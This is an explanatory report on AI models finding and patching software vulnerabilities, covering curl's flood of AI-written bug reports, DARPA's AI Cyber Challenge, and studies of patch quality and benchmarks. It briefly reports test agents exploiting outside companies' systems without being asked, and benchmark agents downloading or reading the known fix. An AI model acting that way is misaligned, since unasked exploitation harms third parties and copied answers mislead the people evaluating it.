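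A matching hash shows that Anthropic had written down the finding by the time it published the hash. It doesn't show that the finding is correct or important. People still have to read the descriptions to judge that, and most are still unpublished.

Garrity reviewed the list around September and found that it didn't match Anthropic's other figures. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings, but the list showed 202. More entries had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates (247) than fixed, which made Garrity question the true positive rate. That inference is weak, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description and needs a new hash. Garrity also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, which is a clearer sign of trouble because reviewers had spent time on flaws that were already gone.

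Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Stenberg reached a similar view about curl, where earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, though he acknowledged that those tools had gone first and had easier bugs to find. By contrast, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in ability that AISI has observed. AISI tested a wider range of hacking skills than finding flaws, but its results make it hard to dismiss Mythos as marketing.

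### When AI learned to find and when it learned to fix

Company announcements are hard to compare because one may describe a model that flags suspicious code and another may describe a model that delivers a finished patch. Lbath and colleagues built a common scale and used it to date each advance since 2024. AI agents collected the evidence from about 53,000 sources, and two of the researchers reviewed every step in the final map.

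The scale for autonomy has six levels, modeled on those for self-driving cars. At the first level, AI contributes nothing. At the second it advises a person, at the third it carries out specific steps that a person sets, and at the fourth it runs the whole task with some human help. At the fifth it completes the task on a given program without help, and at the sixth it also chooses its own targets and works on them for long periods. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level.

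A separate scale measures how often a system's results are correct. A system is "capable" if most of its results are correct, and "expert" if they are correct as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where nobody has published an expert rate. The top category requires expert precision on code that specialists have examined for years, and Mythos Preview reached it in May 2026. If most of a system's results are wrong, its level of autonomy doesn't count. The researchers also grade the evidence, from a developer's own claim, to a report with details that others can check, to independent confirmation.

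The only results at the highest level of autonomy come from incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found and exploited unknown flaws in outside companies' systems.

For work without human help, the map gives these dates:

| Task | Most results correct | Expert precision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Writing patches | October 2025 | September 2026 |

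Patching trails finding by four months in one column and thirteen in the other. The thirteen-month gap depends on a single result at each end. Its start date, August 2025, comes from an agent for Android apps that confirmed 97% of the flaws it reported. The ranges that Lbath and colleagues publish imply that, without this agent, expert precision in finding would date from about May 2026, and the gap would shrink to about four months. The four-month gap in the other column is also uncertain, because it starts from a June 2025 result in which the company's staff reviewed the reports before sending them. Excluding that result would move the start to August.

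The September 2026 date for patching is based on OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service that repairs software for selected partners. Only 0.53% of its fixes were later undone, which is encouraging, but the true error rate could be higher because some fixes may leave part of a flaw in place without anyone noticing.

Lbath and colleagues think expert-level patching probably appears late because few people report whether patches are correct. AI-written patches had reached expert precision by mid-2025 when a person set the individual steps. The evidence grades support their view. Independent parties have confirmed the best results for finding flaws, while the best patching results have weaker support, from reports with details that others can check.

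But the shortage of measurements may itself be related to difficulty, because no check for a correct patch is as quick and clear as a crash is for a flaw. The dates are good evidence that patching lagged by a few months, but they can't establish that it lagged by a year.

### Giving defenders access first

The same model can help attackers and defenders, so a developer can try to favor defenders by letting them use it first. This policy, known as differential access, requires the developer to block misuse, choose defenders whose work protects many other people, and help them use the model. Anthropic had about 50 Glasswing partners in May 2026. It kept Mythos Preview from the public, saying that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

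Limiting access to selected users can leave out people who maintain important software. Stenberg signed a contract to use Mythos Preview and waited for weeks, but never got access. Someone else ran the scan for him.

In August 2026 Anthropic let more defenders use the newer Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reported that customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service could have the model scan code they owned, and would receive only the findings and suggested fixes. TNW (2026) added that a person must approve every patch. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, partly to pay for patching.

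How long this head start lasts depends on how soon someone releases a comparable open-weight model. The developer of such a model can't withdraw it or watch how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. Several groups have measured the delay before comparable open-weight models appear.

| What they compared | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|
| AISI's security tasks and simulated networks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
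| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's assessment of GLM-5.3, September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Twelve security benchmarks, by Lbath and colleagues | about 8 months |
| First unattended discovery in real software, most results correct, by Lbath and colleagues | about 10 months |
| The same at expert precision | about 14 months |

The last two delays are upper limits, because people may have used open-weight models this way earlier without publishing the results. AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the head start seems to be getting shorter. Cost also gives defenders little protection. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

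AISI warned in July that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. The first evidence was mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, well below the newest leading models. But in August, four months after Anthropic's partners had received Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's comparison on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. This single test covered only one skill, and GLM-5.3 may be weaker at others.

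Four months was not long enough for Anthropic's open-source search to get most of its findings to maintainers. When Garrity counted in about September, only about a tenth of the 26,153 candidate flaws had reached one. For most of the rest, the head start on GLM-5.3 had ended before anyone who could fix the flaw knew about it. Glasswing partners who searched their own code were better placed because they could start repairs without waiting for an outside report.

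## Receiving reports and paying for them

A finder who has confirmed a flaw still has to tell someone who can fix it. Many companies and some open-source projects pay outsiders to do this through a bug bounty. In return, the code's owner gets a private report with enough evidence to act on. Usually the money goes to the first person who reports a flaw, and the owner doesn't pay for searches that find nothing.

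Bounties worked well while few people could find flaws and a report took hours to write, because the effort kept weak reports out. Suppose a report takes four hours of a researcher's time, worth $400, and the reward is $500. She will send it only if she thinks it has at least an 80% chance of being right. If an AI model writes the report for $5, it is worth sending at a 1% chance. The project could then receive 100 reports for each real flaw. If each report takes two hours to check at $100 an hour, the project would spend $20,000 on checking in addition to the $500 reward.

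### How curl stopped paying

Curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that many programs use to receive reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a project that pays for flaws in open-source software, supplied the money. By Stenberg's count, the program paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave in February.

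One example in the talk was a May 2025 report of a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The person who reported it attached a demonstration and the output of a debugging tool, but the function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was invented. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

To keep such reports out, he added a question to the form about whether the sender had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned senders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped a little, but not enough, and at the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

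Stenberg suspected the money attracted the worst reports, but the evidence was mixed. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty said its reports had risen by 600%.

The following months didn't settle the question either. Reports fell in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so some people may not have known where to send them. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Reports then arrived faster than ever, and this time most described a real problem.

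| | Reports per week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 | over 15% | $500 to $10,000 |
| 2025 | about 4 | under 5% | $500 to $10,000 |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 | 15 to 16% | none |

The weekly figures for 2024 and 2025 are estimates based on Stenberg's May 2026 comparison of the current rate with those years. The first percentage is typical of the years before 2025. The last percentage comes from *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of a post Stenberg wrote in April.

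The share of reports that described a vulnerability only returned to its old level, but many more reports arrived. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bug bounty had paid for in nearly seven years. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs. Together with the vulnerability reports, roughly three in five gave the maintainers something to fix. Stenberg says invented reports have practically disappeared since spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI.

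Ending the bounty may have discouraged people from bluffing, but better AI models probably did more. In an informal poll, Stenberg found the same trend in dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, and not all of them had changed their rules when curl did.

Most of the new findings were minor. The main exception was a flaw in curl that a researcher at Anthropic found in September using the company's scanner. Under rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and the project paid nothing for the report.

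### Why better reports mean more work

In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes the new reports as easy to generate and hard to process. Each takes hours to days to handle. The better ones take longer because a real vulnerability needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced it and a public advisory, while an invented one needs only a rebuttal.

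The formula from Pesoli and colleagues helps show the effect. In a hypothetical batch of 100 reports, each report costs $5 to generate and takes two hours to check, at $100 an hour, and each valid flaw then takes ten hours to fix.

| | 5% valid | 60% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 100 reports | $500 | $500 |
| Checking them | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | $4,100 | $342 |
| Fixing the valid flaws | $5,000 | $60,000 |
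| Total | $25,500 | $80,500 |
| Cost per fixed flaw | $5,100 | $1,342 |

With the better reports, each fixed flaw costs about a quarter as much, but the total cost more than triples, and the finders pay only $500 of it. The maintainers' work rises from 250 hours to 800. If one report arrives each day, 100 reports take about 14 weeks, so the maintainers need 57 hours a week to keep up. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to what Stenberg described in May. He normally works 50 hours a week on curl, and he was spending almost all his days on security reports.

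Stenberg finds that most of the curl team's time goes into understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. For a project like curl, checking therefore takes more time than in the example's table, and patching takes less.

The few public figures from other projects also suggest that checking reports can cost as much as searching for flaws, or more. In an early collaboration on Firefox, Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker, which accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimated that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, depending on the reviewer's pay and whether each report took half an hour or two hours. They offer this range as a test of the model's assumptions, since nobody has published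 the hours Mozilla spent.

In his slides, Stenberg quotes a more extreme case from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost the company $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. This assumes that an engineer looks at every finding, although another AI model could test and discard many of them first.

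### What exploit buyers pay for

Some flaws are worth far more to people who want to use them. Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, published a price list in 2024 that Pesoli and colleagues cite from press reports. The company offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android, $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage, and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser. By comparison, Google paid outside researchers a little over $17 million in all of 2025, which would have bought about three iPhone exploits at those prices. That total was a record for Google and over 40% more than in 2024.

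Government agencies and bounty programs pay for different things. An agency that pays millions wants reliable access to someone's phone, which usually takes several flaws that work together, on the right versions of the software, without the owner noticing. It also pays for secrecy, because the exploit may stop working once the phone maker learns about it. A bounty program pays to have flaws reported so they can be fixed. It needs enough evidence to find and fix one flaw, whether or not anyone could turn that flaw into an attack.

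So a bounty doesn't have to match an exploit price to attract reports. Few of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities would interest a buyer like Crowdfense. The price difference matters more for the rare flaw that could become part of a working attack, because its finder can sell it privately for much more than the bounty.

It is also wrong to estimate the value of AI's findings by multiplying their number by exploit prices. In Anthropic's early Firefox work, several hundred attempts to write exploits cost about $4,000 and produced two. Both were crude and worked only in a test setup that lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Anthropic said Firefox's other defenses would have stopped them.

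Pesoli and colleagues expect unverified reports to become very cheap, reports with tests and patches to gain value, and dependable exploits to remain a separate, expensive product. The prediction about exploits looks less certain now, because the forecast dates from May 2026 and the experiment used an older model than Mythos Preview. If AI helps several people find the same flaw within weeks, buyers can't expect it to stay secret for long. That should lower the price of any single exploit, but it could also lead buyers to order replacements more often.

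### Duplicate reports and new finders

As finders increasingly report the same flaws, maintainers waste more time on duplicates. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and ten people each report 20 of them. If each person finds a random 20, the maintainers learn of about 89 flaws, and about 111 of the 200 reports are duplicates. If all ten use the same model and find the same 20, the maintainers learn of only those 20 flaws, and 180 of the reports are duplicates.

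The real overlap lies somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has published a good measure of it. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. Attackers tried to use the flaw before the agreed publication date. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes vulnerabilities and fixes, many researchers ask their AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

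The risk of duplicates also gives finders a reason to send reports before checking them properly, because the bounty usually goes to the first reporter. Paying everyone who found a flaw would reduce the pressure to rush, but the program would then pay several times for the same information.

The people who find flaws are changing as well. Lbath and colleagues counted the finders named in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found 10,326 from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People and organizations not named before received 70% of the credits in that period. Their share had fallen every year since 2022, to 51% in 2025. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and a new name may belong to an experienced researcher, so the number of beginners is unknown. Still, the sudden reversal fits the argument in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*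 (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) that AI agents have sharply reduced the skill needed for this work.

Software owners may also be finding more of their own flaws. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own products rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programs, rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that owners have gained the most from AI so far. The inference is shaky, because the organization that issues a record didn't necessarily find the flaw. Curl, for example, issues records for its own software, including many for flaws that outsiders reported.

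### What a program can do now

The most useful rule depends on what is wrong with the reports. In the worked example, requiring good proof might cut checking from two hours per report to half an hour, while requiring a usable patch might halve the ten hours of fixing.

| | 5% valid | 60% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' hours with no new rule | 250 | 800 |
| With good proof | 100 | 650 |
| With a usable patch | 225 | 500 |

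Proof that a flaw is real saves maintainers more time than a patch does when most reports are wrong, and less when most are right. Curl may be an exception because its fixes are quick.

Two bounty programs have started to require proof with each report, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of the effect. Proof of vulnerability should work well against invented reports, because a maintainer can run it and see whether anything happens. Requiring it won't reduce the number of reports much, though. Writing a demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a finder's job, and Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". A working demonstration also doesn't show that the problem matters. Anthropic's scanner supplied demonstrations with its November batch for curl, and most of those findings were still ordinary bugs.

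Rewarding patches helps with the later work of fixing flaws. Stenberg advises finders to include a patch even if it is imperfect, because one that gets 80% of the way still helps the team. He also wants the report to open with a short explanation in the finder's own words, to test whether the finder understands it. Some of the patches in Anthropic's November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

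Lbath and colleagues recommend that programs pay more for reviews, patches and backports than for further findings. They say this is their own deduction and hasn't been tested against the records. They also list the Internet Bug Bounty, which funded curl's rewards, among the sources reporting that flaws are now being found faster than they can be fixed. Google has shifted its Android and Chrome rewards toward the kinds of reports and flaws it values most. Pesoli and colleagues read this as an early move toward paying more for better evidence and less for volume, but Google's announcement alone can't show whether the change worked.

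Programs could also limit who may report. People often suggest that curl charge a small fee, but Stenberg has rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create work, and some people with real findings couldn't or wouldn't pay. A small fee also might not deter many bluffers. In the earlier example of a $5 report and a $500 reward, a $10 fee raises the chance of success a sender needs to break even from 1% to only 3%. Without a reward, a small fee would matter more, but it would fall on people offering free help.

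Accepting reports only from people with a good record would reduce the load more, but it would also do more harm. Most of curl's reporters have never sent it anything before, and newcomers received most of the credits in the public catalogue. A program that shut them out would miss many real flaws.

Projects can also spend less effort on minor flaws. Curl's stricter standard for vulnerabilities does this, but the project can't ignore the smallest ones, because a finder can appeal to the organization that oversees the public catalogue. One finder did so in February 2026 over a bug that curl had already fixed in December. The bug mattered only for a kind of website address that normal internet lookups don't allow. Curl had to explain its decision three times before the organization agreed in June.

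Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users have the fix. He doubts that it reduces the work per report, but hopes to spread the work among more people. The public list should also reduce duplicates if finders check it before reporting. It is too early to know whether enough volunteers will help.

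Curl also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026, and several other projects took a similar break. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, worked on neglected features and received only one report, a private email that he ignored. But the pause did not slow the search for flaws. Other security teams he belongs to saw almost no drop in reports in July, and he expected some of curl's to arrive in August instead, with more duplicates. Curl's September release fixed nine vulnerabilities and its October release fixed 22. Some of that increase may come from reports delayed in July, though many were arriving anyway. By late October he was again describing the maintainers as overloaded.

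More paid maintainers would help with both valid and invalid reports. In May Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could hire more developers. The July pause gave them another reason to buy, because customers with contracts kept full support all month. Although curl runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, the pause brought in no new customers.

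## Writing a fix and checking that it works

Stenberg finds that fixes for curl are usually quick once his team understands the problem, but his team knows curl's code thoroughly. An AI agent is often new to the project it is repairing, and it relies on automatic checks to learn whether a change worked. Some incorrect patches pass those checks, so estimates of how well AI repairs software depend heavily on how hard the researchers looked for such patches.

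### From a crash to a proposed patch

To repair the image library, a patching system would start with the source code, the picture that crashes the library and a report of the crash. It would first look for the cause, which may be far from where the program stopped. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) gives an example from CodeMender, Google's patching agent. The crash report showed that a program had gone past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. A length check where the program crashed would have left that mistake in the code.

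Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, built a system called Kumushi around this search for the cause. Kumushi uses a fuzzer, a program that runs software on huge numbers of altered inputs. For 12 hours, the fuzzer alters the crashing input and keeps the versions that still cause a crash. These usually reach the same flaw by different routes, so a function that runs on many of the routes is a good suspect. Kumushi scores each function from 0 to 1 on separate kinds of evidence and combines the scores:

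combined score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Suppose a function was active at the moment of the crash, which scores 0.85, and had also handled the memory involved, which scores 0.95. Its combined score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. A function with only the first kind of evidence scores 0.85. The AI model then receives a shortlist of 20 functions with their code.

Next, the agent edits the code and builds the program. Many attempts fail at this step for reasons that have little to do with the flaw. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers that develops patching systems, reports that an agent wrote 20 patches for the web server nginx and only 5 compiled. When the team also showed the model two definitions from elsewhere in the code, 18 of 20 compiled.

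If the build succeeds, the system reruns the proof of vulnerability. One run isn't always enough, because some flaws cause a crash only occasionally. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran each proof ten times in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. The system then runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

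This loop makes a large difference. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several approaches on 100 real flaws in Python programs. An agent that could run the code repaired 41 of them. The same model repaired only 4 when it had to write the patch in a single attempt, even though the researchers told it which lines the developers had changed.

Some systems add more checks at the end, such as asking another AI model to judge the patch or running a fuzzer on the repaired program to see whether it still crashes. In most real projects, a person then reviews the patch.

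### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the largest public test of such systems, the AI Cyber Challenge. For the final in 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Systems from seven teams then worked for about 143 hours without human help. A patch earned three times as many points as a proof of vulnerability. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results of all the teams:

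| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

In the final, the teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They patched 80% of the flaws they found. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the patches had to do more than stop a crash, because the organizers checked them by hand afterwards.

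The final scores are an imperfect measure of how well each system could repair code. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, studied the systems' code and records and concluded that reliability explained most of the difference between teams. Building one program, the network analyzer Wireshark, produced about a terabyte of files, which probably made two of the systems fail. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

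Every contest system failed to fix the same seven flaws in Java programs, as did two simpler agents that Zhang and colleagues tried later. Four of the seven made a program run forever. A program that hangs gives much less information about where the mistake is than one that crashes, and most patching systems depend on that information.

In February 2026, Team Atlanta, which won the contest, tested newer models on the same 63 flaws. It tried ten combinations of four coding agents and five models, giving each the input that triggered the crash. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 flaws (71%), compared with 33 (52%) for an agent from 2025 under the same conditions. A single off-the-shelf agent could now repair about as many flaws as all seven contest systems together, although the contest systems had to find the flaws first. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between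 agents may be due to chance.

### CodeMender and the Defense Factory

By October 2025, after six months of development, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. CodeMender tests its patches with several kinds of program analysis, and a second AI model compares the old and new code to look for unintended changes. At the time, Google researchers also reviewed every patch before submitting it. The 72 fixes show that CodeMender can produce useful patches, but Popa and Flynn do not say how many the reviewers rejected, so its accuracy is unknown.

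In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that the combined service offers patches only for memory flaws in C and C++ programs. A crash provides the clearest check for these flaws. Each patch has to compile, stop the crash and pass the functional tests, and Google engineers read it during the trial period. Google also sells CodeMender to businesses (*Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, Infosecurity Magazine).

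*The defender's window is closing* describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, which began as an urgent search for flaws in the company's own systems, involving more than 250 people. Agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service. They succeeded for 19.5% of findings, and OpenAI puts the false-positive rate after this step at 0.81%. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the patches. The agents tested them against running services to check whether the flaw was gone and normal functions still worked. People review the important changes.

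OpenAI's rollback rate of 0.53%, the share of fixes it later undid, mostly counts fixes that caused visible trouble. Suppose a company installs 1,000 fixes and undoes 5 because they broke something. If another 200 block the known attack but leave its cause in place, the services keep running and nobody has a reason to undo them. The rollback rate is still 0.5%, although a fifth of the fixes are inadequate. The rate also leaves out fixes that reviewers rejected and mistakes that engineers corrected with a second fix.

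The 0.53% is therefore good evidence that the patches rarely broke OpenAI's services, but weak evidence that they removed the flaws. OpenAI could get better evidence from its checks on installed fixes, which already found that some approved patches had not reached all of its machines. It has not published how often an attack still worked after a fix, or how many fixes the 0.53% covers.

### How a bad patch passes the checks

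The obvious patch for the image library passed the tests but rejected valid pictures and left the function that copies titles unsafe. Le, Shi and Xing describe a real case in PHP, whose `range` function lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed when one endpoint was 9.9 and the other was an empty list. The developers fixed the condition that decided how to treat endpoints of different types. A more defensive patch would raise an error in this part of the code unless both endpoints were text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP deliberately allows a number to be combined with text that contains a number, such as 9.9 and "0". The defensive patch rejects these combinations too, so it would break any website that relied on them.

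Mistakes like this are common. Team Atlanta reviewed all 630 patches from its February test by hand. Depending on the agent, roughly 20 to 40% of the patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. The team sorted these 145 patches by type of error, placing some in more than one category.

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behavior | 55 |
| Stopped the crash without removing its cause | 38 |
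| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about the patch | 4 |

Some of the errors came from not knowing how a project works. In Wireshark, many agents limited a copy by the length given in a network packet, although an attacker can set that length to any number. Other errors were hard to see. In a study of earlier agents, Zhang and colleagues found a patch for an image library that stopped the crash but gave some pixels at the edges the wrong colors, which no test covered.

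### The 1Password study

The most discouraging recent results come from the password manager company 1Password. Its researchers chose six serious flaws that had only recently become public, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, and the AI tools Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Each complete fix required changes in several files, functions or code paths.

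In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for approved security work. Each model worked in three ways: writing a patch in one attempt, revising it with the help of an automatic check, and exploring the code freely. The researchers combined these with nine prompts for each flaw, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the right fix. With 20 attempts at each combination, this produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the published fix.

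1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), first published in August and updated in October, gives these results for the remaining 6,080 patches:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

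The researchers had expected about two-thirds of the patches to succeed. Even some of the successful ones were fragile. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows blocked the way to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In Spring AI, for example, both models often filtered certain characters out of a user's text before it reached a component that could run commands. Someone might later find another way to reach that component, so the right fix was to replace it with a restricted version.

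When the prompt contained only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when it contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. A mistaken report can therefore harm the repair as well as waste a maintainer's time. But even with correct information, more than two-thirds of the patches weren't clean, so better diagnosis alone would not have solved the problem.

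Critics responded that the study's settings had limited the models' performance. The researchers had used default tool settings, limited spending, and run GPT-5.5 at medium effort. An average attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the automatic checks. 1Password acknowledged in October that these limits may have affected the results. The wrong information in some prompts explains only a small part of the low score, since correct information raised it by just five points. More time and better tools might have helped more. The researchers did not test that, but 1Password has released its patches and software, so others can.

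The number of patches also makes the study look more precise than it is. There were only six flaws, and the success rate varied considerably between them. Thousands of attempts give a good estimate for those six, but are much weaker evidence about complex flaws in general.

### What stricter checks reveal

Le, Shi and Xing measured how much a model's score for fixing bugs depends on how its patches are checked. They collected 112 bugs, from 84 projects, that developers had already fixed and covered with new tests. They then ran three generations of Claude models on these bugs and checked the patches in three ways.

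| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. Nearly all the patches passed the existing tests, so those tests were little help in telling good patches from bad ones. A good patch can fail the developers' tests because it differs from the design they chose, so Le, Shi and Xing treat the last column as a lower limit on the share of good patches.

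In the paper's own results, the pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 17 points from the oldest model to the newest, while the rate of stopped crashes rose by about 12. This contradicts the paper's claim that the models improved much more slowly on the developers' tests than at stopping crashes. The gap between the two rates is still 30 points, but it is shrinking.

Wang and colleagues used human reviewers as well as automatic checks to compare Kumushi with Codex on 178 memory flaws in C and C++ programs. Both systems used the same model. Kumushi produced patches that passed the automatic checks, including 12 hours of fuzzing, for 85.4% of the flaws, and Codex did so for 86.0%. Graduate students with experience in security research then reviewed the passing patches without knowing which system had written them. They judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's patches and 77.8% of Codex's removed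 the cause of the flaw. On the 144 flaws where both systems had a passing patch, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and rated the rest equal. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0065).

This suggests that looking harder for the cause leads to better patches, but Kumushi may also have been helped by written advice on what makes a good fix, which Codex didn't receive. Kumushi also cost more, averaging $4.02 per flaw against $0.86 for Codex.

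In the same study, Codex wrote 174 patches that stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests. A fuzzer found new crashes in 21 of them, and reviewers then decided that another 34 had only treated a symptom. So the fuzzer caught 21 of the 55 inadequate patches, or about 38%.

Good tests can do much better. For the Python flaws, Bui and colleagues used the security tests that developers had written for their own fixes, plus each project's functional tests. Of 119 patches that passed the security tests, 15 broke something else. The researchers checked the other 104 by hand and found that 98 did the same thing as the developers' fixes, so the automatic checks were right about 94% of the time in this case. But the security tests existed only because a developer had already understood and fixed the flaw, and someone has to write new ones for a new flaw.

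### Faults in the benchmarks

A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can also mislead for reasons unrelated to patch quality. When Le, Shi and Xing told the agent how to build and test each C or C++ program, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. The share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a gain of two bugs out of 25.

Some agents found the answer instead of working it out. One searched the web and downloaded the developers' fix. Another found an earlier fix for a similar bug in the project's history and copied its approach. A third read a file containing the correct patch, which the researchers had left accessible in an earlier version of their setup. A model trained on such results would learn to look for answers, just as one trained on patches that merely stop a crash would learn to write more of them.

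Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. In one setup, a hidden safety check delayed every command by two minutes, so the agent could run out of time on large projects. In another, an agent fixed the bug correctly and then improved the project's tests. Those changes prevented the benchmark from adding the developers' tests, so the benchmark recorded a failure. Le, Shi and Xing examined five benchmarks that researchers use with AI agents and found that each had at least one of the problems on their list.

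*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) addresses several of these problems. The researchers planted new flaws in real projects, blocked internet access and kept 150 of their 250 tasks secret. The agent learns what the software does and what kinds of attackers it faces, but has to find the flaw itself. A patch succeeds only if it blocks the attacks and the software still works. AI judges and people also looked for cases where the automatic check was too lenient or too strict.

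Claude Opus 5.5 did best in their comparison, solving 67.1% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 79.2% at least once in four attempts, but a defender would benefit from the extra attempts only if she could tell which one had worked. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 57.6% at 4 cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Google reports a higher score, 71.0%, for its Gemini 4 Carbon model (O'Shei, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*).

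### Why the results differ

The table shows the best result from each study under its strictest measure. For 1Password, it shows the average of both models.

| Study | Flaws | Newest models | Requirement for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
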